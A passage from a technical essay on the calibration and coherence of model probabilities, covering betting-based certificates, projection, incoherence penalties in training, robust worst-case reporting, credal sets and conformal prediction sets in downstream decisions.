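Kato uses incoherence to detect poor calibration without recorded outcomes. Suppose a model's answers to a question and to its negation add up to 1.19 on average. If both answers were calibrated, their averages would match how often each event happens, and those frequencies add up to 1. The average calibration error over the two questions must therefore be at least half of 0.19, or 0.095.

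The average total can be exactly 1 even when individual pairs of answers are incoherent, and the answers may then all be calibrated. Kato's example uses an event A that happens half the time.

| Case | Price of A | Price of not-A | Opponent's trades | Certain profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 1 | 0.5 | Sells both tickets for 1.5 and pays out 1 | 0.5 |
| A does not happen | 0 | 0.5 | Buys both tickets for 0.5 and collects 1 | 0.5 |

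The model reports 1 for A whenever A happens and 0 whenever it doesn't. It always reports 0.5 for not-A, which happens half the time. Its reports on each question are therefore perfectly calibrated, but an opponent who can see both prices makes 0.5 on every pair. A vendor can correctly describe such a model as calibrated even though its prices guarantee a loss to anyone who offers to buy and sell at them.

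For this reason, Kato limits what the bettor can see. The bettor's stake on each question may depend only on the answer to that question, and he assumes the worst possible outcome for his bets. Kato proves that the bettor's average profit is never more than the model's average calibration error across the questions. A positive profit therefore proves that the error is at least that large, and Kato calls this result a certificate. In the example above, the bettor has to make the same bet on not-A in both cases, and he cannot make a profit.

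Kato applied the method to four models, including Jev, that sorted news articles into four categories and encyclopedia entries into 14. One combination of model and dataset failed a pilot test, and the other seven had positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194. Each certificate was between about half and nine-tenths of the corresponding estimate that used the true labels. A certificate does not identify which of the linked answers is wrong.

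A model with a certificate of zero can still be badly calibrated. The robust model for late parcels has a certificate of zero because its prices of 0.5 for "late" and 0.5 for "not late" are coherent, but it is badly calibrated for northern parcels.

### Quoting two prices

The company can protect itself by buying below the model's number p_i and selling above it. Suppose it buys at p_i − ε and sells at p_i + ε for every event i. As with lower prices in general, it avoids a sure loss if and only if some probability distribution gives every event a probability between its two prices. The smallest ε that avoids a sure loss is the distance from the model's numbers to the nearest coherent ones, so it equals the profit that Andrews and Sarkar measure.

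For the three prices 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, ε must be at least 0.117. For Mistral Small 3.2, it would have to average about 0.20, so the company would buy a ticket the model priced at 0.50 for 0.30 and sell it for 0.70. At these prices, it would rarely trade. For GPT-OSS-120B, an average ε of 0.002 would be enough, but on about six of the 100 stock-days it would have to be 0.01 or more. The company also has to allow for every question the opponent might combine, and linked questions increase the ε it needs.

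A gap of this size prevents sure losses, but the company can still lose on average to someone who knows which region a parcel is in. To prevent that too, it would have to quote the lowest and highest rates, which are 0.25 apart for every label.

### Moving to the nearest coherent prices

The company could instead replace the model's numbers with coherent ones before quoting them. One method, called projection, picks the coherent prices with the smallest total squared distance from the originals, which lowers the total squared error whatever happens. In the three-label example, the prices become 0.383, 0.333 and 0.283, and the total squared error falls by about 0.041 whether the parcel comes in the morning, the afternoon or the evening.

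The correction applies to the whole set of prices and can make a single price worse. In Kato's example, it changes the prices of 1 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25, and the prices of 0 and 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.75. The total squared error falls, but the model now gives A a price of 0.75 when A always happens, so that price is no longer calibrated. Kato notes that projection makes every certificate zero but may increase the calibration error for individual questions.

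Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried projection on a small language model's answers to factual questions. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent when the linked questions were a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent when they were two wordings of the same claim.

Projection also requires the company to know which questions are linked. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, collects the model's answers and adjusts them until no one can profit from the differences. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. The adjusted answers can still break even the targeted rule. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for three wordings of one question, and the forecaster adjusts each answer using only the next wording,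 the first two answers become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

A company cannot in general check every combination of questions either. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether a large set of logically related probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Checking small groups is much easier, but protects the company only against opponents who bet on small groups.

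### Limiting the stakes

If the company cannot prevent a sure loss, it can limit the loss by capping the opponent's total stake. With a cap of S, his guaranteed profit is at most S times the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. If the cap is 100 units, he could guarantee himself about 0.2 units from GPT-OSS-120B's average prices and about 20 from Mistral Small 3.2's.

A logarithmic market maker limits the loss by changing its prices. If it starts at 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its complement, the opponent maximises his certain profit by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. This earns him 0.010, in units of the market maker's subsidy, and leaves no further certain profit, because the prices now add up to 1. But if the company returns to the model's original numbers for the next customer, the opponent can make the same profit again.

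A similar limit applies when the incoherence is over time, so that a model's price today differs from the average of the prices it will give after news. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates that if bettors cannot lose more than they have, the largest share of wealth an opponent can take for certain is D/(1 + D), where D is the largest difference, for any event, between today's probability and the average later one. When D is 0.10, the share is about 9 per cent.

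### Training a model against a bettor

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using de Finetti's result to evaluate language models and to train them with a penalty for incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar add that the linear program could give an exact reward for a whole set of related answers, whereas ordinary training rewards each answer separately.

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training can make a model incoherent even with unlimited data. Suppose half the people who wrote the training texts assert a claim, the other half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts the texts perfectly will give the claim a higher probability, say 0.7, when a question is in the first group's style, and a lower one, say 0.3, when it is in the second group's. This is correct for the training texts, because style is evidence of who is writing. But a user's choice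 of style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. An opponent who buys a ticket on the claim from the model at 0.3 and sells it back at 0.7 makes 0.4 for certain.

Dragonevskiy then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions and added a penalty equal to the bettor's best guaranteed profit. The bettor could combine bets on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in Russian and in English. Half of the first runs failed. In some, the model answered 0.5 to everything, and in others it gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. The penalty could not prevent either failure because the answers were coherent. The next version also penalised squared error on claims whose truth was known.

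| Measure | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained on facts with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit, claim and negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit, two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The model became more coherent without losing accuracy. When Dragonevskiy removed the bettor and kept the penalty for squared error, the profit on negations fell only to 0.118 and the profit on the two formats did not fall, so most of the improvement came from the bettor. These are small experiments by one author and have not been peer reviewed. With the same settings, one of four runs on a model with 7 billion parameters collapsed, though none of four other runs with different settings did.

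Before any of this training, the larger model already looked almost perfectly coherent on Dragonevskiy's main measure, with a median guaranteed profit of 0.0001. But it answered most questions with near certainty, and a model that reports 0 for a claim and 1 for its negation passes the negation test whether or not the claim is true. An opponent who knows the claim is true can buy a ticket on it for almost nothing and collect 1.

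## When a model's numbers feed a later decision

Most people who use a model's probabilities never trade at them. Dispatchers, doctors and planning programs use them in decisions with their own losses, which the engineers who trained the model may know nothing about. A worst-case probability can then be too optimistic for one user and suitably cautious for another.

### Two users of the same report

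The courier company's robust model gives every parcel a 0.5 chance of arriving late because, among late rates from 0.1 to 0.5, the lowest achievable expected log loss is greatest at 0.5. Nine parcels in ten come from the northern depot, so 14 per cent arrive late.

Suppose someone can pay 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if a parcel is late. She believes the reported rate of 0.50, so she expects to gain 0.20 and buys the ticket. A maxmin chooser would refuse, because at the worst rate for a buyer, 0.10, the ticket loses 0.20 on average. At the true rate of 0.14, she loses an average of 0.16 per ticket.

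Another user will suffer a harm of 1 if a parcel is late, and can prevent it by paying 0.30 for a faster van. He believes the report, expects a harm of 0.50 and pays. He would also pay under maxmin, because the worst rate for him is 0.50. The table gives each user's average result at the true rate and at the worst rate in the range.

| Forecast | Buyer | True rate | Worst rate | Preventer | True rate | Worst rate |
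|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Refuses | 0 | 0 | Does not pay | −0.14 | −0.50 |
| 0.50 | Buys | −0.16 | −0.20 | Pays | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 to 0.5, with maxmin | Refuses | 0 | 0 | Pays | −0.30 | −0.30 |

No single number can lead to the choices in the last row. If the rate is r, buying the ticket improves the buyer's average result by r − 0.30, and paying for the van improves the preventer's by the same amount. Both therefore act if the reported rate is above 0.30, and neither acts if it is below. Under maxmin, only the preventer acts, because late parcels help the buyer and hurt the preventer.

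The ticket is a gamble for her, but he could even buy it at the same price as insurance, since its payout would cancel the harm. So the engineers would have to know what else a user stands to gain or lose, as well as which bet she will make.

This difficulty is specific to users who care about their worst expected result. Suppose both users instead minimise their worst regret, the most they could lose on average by not having made the better choice. Acting at a cost of 0.30 has a worst regret of 0.20, at the rate of 0.10, and not acting also has a worst regret of 0.20, at the rate of 0.50. Both should therefore act only if the cost is below 0.30, so every such user can make a yes/no decision about this event by comparing their cost with the midpoint. Using midpoints for several events at once has the same flaw as the midpoint rule that Elga rejected. In the four-region example, the three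 midpoints add up to 0.975, so a company that sold one ticket on each at those prices would lose 0.025 for certain.

### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Training a model against every mixture of the depots guarantees that its expected log loss is at most 0.693 on any of them. The guarantee covers only the loss the engineers trained with, and a different loss can have a different worst distribution. A cautious user therefore has to apply maxmin to her own costs. If the engineers know those costs, they can do this for her and report the best action. This explains why, among Fröhlich and Williamson's models, those trained for the costs they would face did best. Tailoring the output to one user's costs does not help a user whose costs differ.

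With one known population, the same forecast can serve every user. Verma and colleagues restate Georgy Noarov and Aaron Roth's result that a user who treats a perfectly calibrated forecast as the true probability makes the best decisions on average that the forecast allows, whatever her losses. A hospital could then apply one risk threshold to all its patients when it orders an expensive test. In the table, the calibrated report of 0.14 gives both users their best average result at the true rate. The robust report of 0.5 would give them their best average result if every parcel came from the southern depot, where it is calibrated.

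### Caution added twice

People who receive a probability often add a safety margin of their own. Suppose the preventer's manager knows that models can be wrong and adds 0.20 to every reported probability. The reported 0.50 becomes 0.70, so he approves a payment of 0.60 to prevent a harm of 1. But no rate in the range is above 0.50, so the payment exceeds the expected harm by at least 0.10 under every distribution the engineers considered, and by 0.46 at the true rate. Maxmin never recommends an action that does worse than another by some fixed amount under every prior. Double pessimism, the combination of caution in the model's report and the manager's added margin, can lead to such an action even though there is a good reason for each.

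The same margin can also be too small. If the ticket buyer subtracts 0.20 from the report, she gets 0.30, still above her lower price of 0.10, so she will buy at 0.25 and lose 0.11 a ticket on average. Whether the two margins add up or cancel depends on which side of the event the user is on, and she cannot tell which from a report of 0.5 alone.

The second margin sometimes has a different purpose. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines a set of probabilities with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share τ of outcomes (the worst fifth if τ is 0.2). The table gives the most a user would pay to prevent a harm of 1 under each form of caution.

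| How the user rates the harm | Rate of 0.14 | Worst rate, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all outcomes | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Average over the worst fifth of outcomes | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The tail average is itself a worst case, because it equals the highest expected loss over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/τ times as likely as the original does. A rate of 0.14 can therefore rise to 0.70 when τ is 0.2. Using both kinds of caution means taking the worst case of a worst case, and here the user would accept a certain loss of almost 1 to avoid a harm whose average size is 0.14.

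Löhr and colleagues defend combining a set of probabilities with a tail average because each deals with a separate problem. The set protects a user who may be wrong about the odds, but a user who averages over outcomes may still accept a known and severe risk. The tail average protects against severe outcomes but fails if their estimated probability is too low. The method therefore has one setting for the width of the set and another for the tail, which is safer than letting two people add margins without knowing about each other.

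### Handing over the range

If the engineers pass on the whole set, each user can apply her own costs to it. Löhr and colleagues assign costs in a triage problem. Suppose doctors have ruled out flu, and the model gives sepsis a probability between 0.02 and 0.35.

| Action | Cost if healthy | Cost if septic | Worst expected cost | Worst expected cost above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 20 | 7.00 | 4.20 |
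| Treat for flu | 6 | 14 | 8.80 | 2.10 |
| Intensive care | 8 | 2 | 7.88 | 0 |

A maxmin hospital sends the patient home because that option has the lowest worst-case expected cost, 7.00. Löhr and colleagues propose a rule that counts only the part of each cost above a threshold v, which they choose with held-out data to mark the start of the tail. If v is 8, the hospital chooses intensive care under this rule. With the range, the hospital can compare both answers.

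Suppose the hospital receives only the number 0.35, which worst-case training under log loss would produce from this range. Intensive care then has an expected cost of 5.90, against 7.00 for sending the patient home, so a hospital that minimizes expected cost chooses intensive care. If the sepsis probability is really 0.02, the expected cost of intensive care is 7.88, which is higher than the 5.90 calculated from 0.35.

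A range helps only if it is wide where the model has little relevant training data. The intervals that Hofman and colleagues build narrow as the total amount of training data grows, even for inputs unlike any in the data. Löhr and colleagues compare each new input with the training examples whose representations in the network are most similar, give closer examples more weight, and keep every distribution that fits those examples nearly as well as the best one. If 14 per cent of similar parcels were late but the weights of all the similar parcels add up to only 10, a threshold of 15 per cent gives a range of about 0.02 to 0.42, compared with the 0.08 to 0.22 that 100 parcels gave. When the researchers progressively corrupted images of blood cells, these sets grew as the classifier's accuracy fell, while those of six rival methods barely grew.

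They also trained a network on images of tissue and measured its average log loss over the worst 1, 5 and 20 per cent of test cases, on clean images and at five levels of corruption. Their method did as well as or better than two methods that train a single model for the tail. Its loss over all cases was slightly higher at low levels of corruption and lower at high levels.

Their driving task shows more clearly what the set contributes. A simulated car can reach its goal by a short route through three hazard cells, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, or by a safe detour. The short route crashes on about 27 per cent of drives but has a higher average reward, 20.4 against 14 for the detour. The agents know the crash probabilities only from a fixed dataset with 1 to 50 observations of each hazard cell. Löhr and colleagues drew 150 such datasets and simulated each planned route 1,000 times.

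| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities, average reward | Nearly always takes the short route | Crashes on 27% of drives, with an average reward of 19.1 |
| Estimated probabilities, worst tenth of outcomes | Takes the short route while the data contain no crash | Unsafe when observations are few |
| Set of probabilities, worst tenth of outcomes | Takes the detour | Never crashes, with a reward of 14 |

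The second agent is averse to severe outcomes, but it estimates a crash probability of zero for any cell with no recorded crash, so it has no severe outcome to avoid there. The set gives such a cell an upper crash probability of 0.85 after one observation and 0.21 after eight. The safe agent earns about 5 points less average reward than the first. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the reward counts the full harm of a crash. No agent combined the set with average reward. Such an agent would switch to the short route once enough data showed that the crash probabilities were near 0.1, so the tail rule is what keeps the car on the detour in the long run.

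Small margins add up over the detour, which passes through 25 cells, each with 1,000 observations and no crashes. The set allows each cell a crash probability of up to about 0.0019. If every cell is at its upper limit, the detour has a crash probability of 0.046. With only 50 observations per cell and still no crashes, that probability would be about 0.61. Löhr and colleagues note that the agent prefers the detour only if these cells have enough observations.

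The total is large because the method finds the worst case for each cell separately. If we apply the same 15 per cent threshold to the data for the whole detour, the detour's crash probability can be at most 0.0019, because setting all 25 cells to their limits would make the data far less likely than the threshold allows. Like a rectangular set of priors, the cell-by-cell set contains every combination of the cells' probabilities. This makes step-by-step planning easier, but on long routes it adds caution that the evidence does not support.

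### Sets of outcomes

Engineers can also pass on a set of possible outcomes without probabilities. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to build a set of labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over inputs. The guarantee requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A set containing only "on time" covers 86 per cent of the courier's parcels now, but would cover only half if they all came from the southern depot.

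A natural way to use such a set is to choose the action with the best worst-case result over its labels. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved that this is the best policy for a user who knows only the set and wants the highest utility she can guarantee with probability 1 − α. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) adds that she loses nothing by receiving a set instead of the full distribution if the set is designed for her utility. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) connects the policy to maxmin choice on the ground that conformal sets do not tell the user how probable each label is.

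This user ignores whatever happens in the remaining share α of cases. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider a user who cares about her expected loss, which a rare disaster can dominate. The worst distribution then puts probability 1 − α on the most costly label in the set and α on the most costly label outside it, if that one costs more. The worst expected loss of an action is

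worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside, or 0 if this is negative)

The test of the rule used chest X-rays with four labels: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The table shows two of the four possible actions, under low and high penalties for mistakes, when the set contains only "normal".

| Action | Loss if normal | Highest loss otherwise | Worst expected loss, α = 0.05 | Worst expected loss, α = 0.10 |
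|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action, low costs | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No action, high costs | 0 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| More tests, either costs | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Kiyani and colleagues' rule recommends no action in every case, because it considers only the label "normal". Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, the user orders more tests when mistakes cause large losses and α is 0.10. The same set of labels therefore leads to different acts for users with different losses.

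Over 20 random splits of the X-ray data, the two rules performed similarly with the low costs. With the high costs and larger values of α, the rule that considers only the set had sharply higher losses, while Wang and Dobriban's rule stayed stable and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. With the low costs, acting on the model's calibrated probabilities had the lowest average loss but led to many more of the worst mistakes. Wang and Dobriban derive their rule by assuming that the set covers the truth with probability 1 − α for every input. This is not achievable in general, and the sets used in the tests had that coverage only on average.

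A prediction set at one value of α also omits information the method has already computed. Conformal prediction gives each label a score from 0 to 1, called a p-value, and keeps the labels that score above α. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* that the full list of scores, once the highest is raised to 1, is equivalent to a set of probability distributions in which an event is at most as probable as the highest score among its labels. Suppose α is 0.10 and two patients have the same prediction set, with "normal" scoring highest for both. If the best competing label scores 0.09 for the first patient, taking no action under the high costs could have an expected loss of up to 9, and the user should order tests. If it scores 0.02 for the second, the limit is 2 and she need not.

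### Predictions that will change

Some decisions depend on what a model will predict after more data arrive. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Jamie Reason and colleagues call a model coherent for such a decision if its current prediction equals the average of its later predictions, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the new data. Maxmin choosers can fail a similar condition. For example, either answer from the referee lowers the coin ticket's value to its owner from 50 to 20.

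Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.50 today. By its own estimate, it is equally likely to give 0.30 or 0.50 tomorrow, an average of 0.40. The model's owner trades at the probabilities it gives.

| Trade | If tomorrow's price is 0.30 | If tomorrow's price is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Today, buys a ticket on the event | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Today, sells a promise to pay tomorrow's price | +0.40 | +0.40 |
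| Tomorrow, pays what she promised | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Tomorrow, sells the ticket at that day's price | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The opponent needs the promise because, unlike the value of the coin ticket, the price may not fall.

The certain loss is at most D/(1 + D), where D is the largest gap between today's probability and the average later one. This limit comes from requiring the owner to be able to cover whatever she might owe. If she starts with wealth of 1, she can trade at most 1/(1 + D) tickets, and she loses D on each. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of trades at the model's prices can take more from her.

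Worst-case training can create such a difference if engineers repeat it after learning something new. In Grünwald and Halpern's prediction problem, a model trained once under log loss reports the known rate of 2/3 whatever X is, because the least favourable distribution makes X irrelevant. If engineers solve the worst-case problem again after seeing X, the answer is 0.5. A company that quotes 2/3 before seeing X and 0.5 afterwards has D = 1/6, so an opponent can take a seventh of its wealth.

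An opponent can exploit any such difference, but the difference changes a decision only if it is larger for some options than for others. Reason and colleagues study models that choose which observation to collect next so that a later prediction is less uncertain. One formula subtracts the expected later uncertainty from the model's current uncertainty. Another subtracts it from the uncertainty of the average later prediction. The two are equal for a coherent model, so researchers have used them interchangeably.

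With an approximate model of a straight line, the first formula gave one observation the higher score (0.037 against 0.013), and the second gave the other the higher score (0.045 against 0.014). Exact Bayesian calculation gave the same ranking as the second. Across eight kinds of approximate model and 1,000 simulated tasks, the two formulas chose different data in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The first formula's choices led to higher losses on average for every model. A third formula, the average distance between later and current predictions, differed from the second in only 1 to 20 per cent of decisions.

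The amount of incoherence did not predict how much a changed choice would raise log loss. A neural network with uncertain weights and a transformer that updates by reading more data were about equally incoherent, but a changed choice raised log loss by 0.030 for the first and 0.0035 for the second. Across models, the increase depended mainly on how accurate the predictions were before the update.

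However, incoherence can do a lot of harm when it affects a long series of choices. In another experiment, an approximate model started with 25 data points and chose 100 more, one at a time. With the first formula, it chose worse data than random selection would have. With the second, the same model did almost as well as exact Bayesian calculation, with an average excess loss of 0.008. Fixing the problem would have required changing only the formula that used the model's predictions.

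Among the models Reason and colleagues tested, TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, had the lowest log loss on seven of eight datasets. But on every classification task it was at least ten times as incoherent as a cruder approximation, by a measure that compares the systematic shift in a model's predictions with the spread of its updates. None of the models they tested was trained with a worst-case loss.
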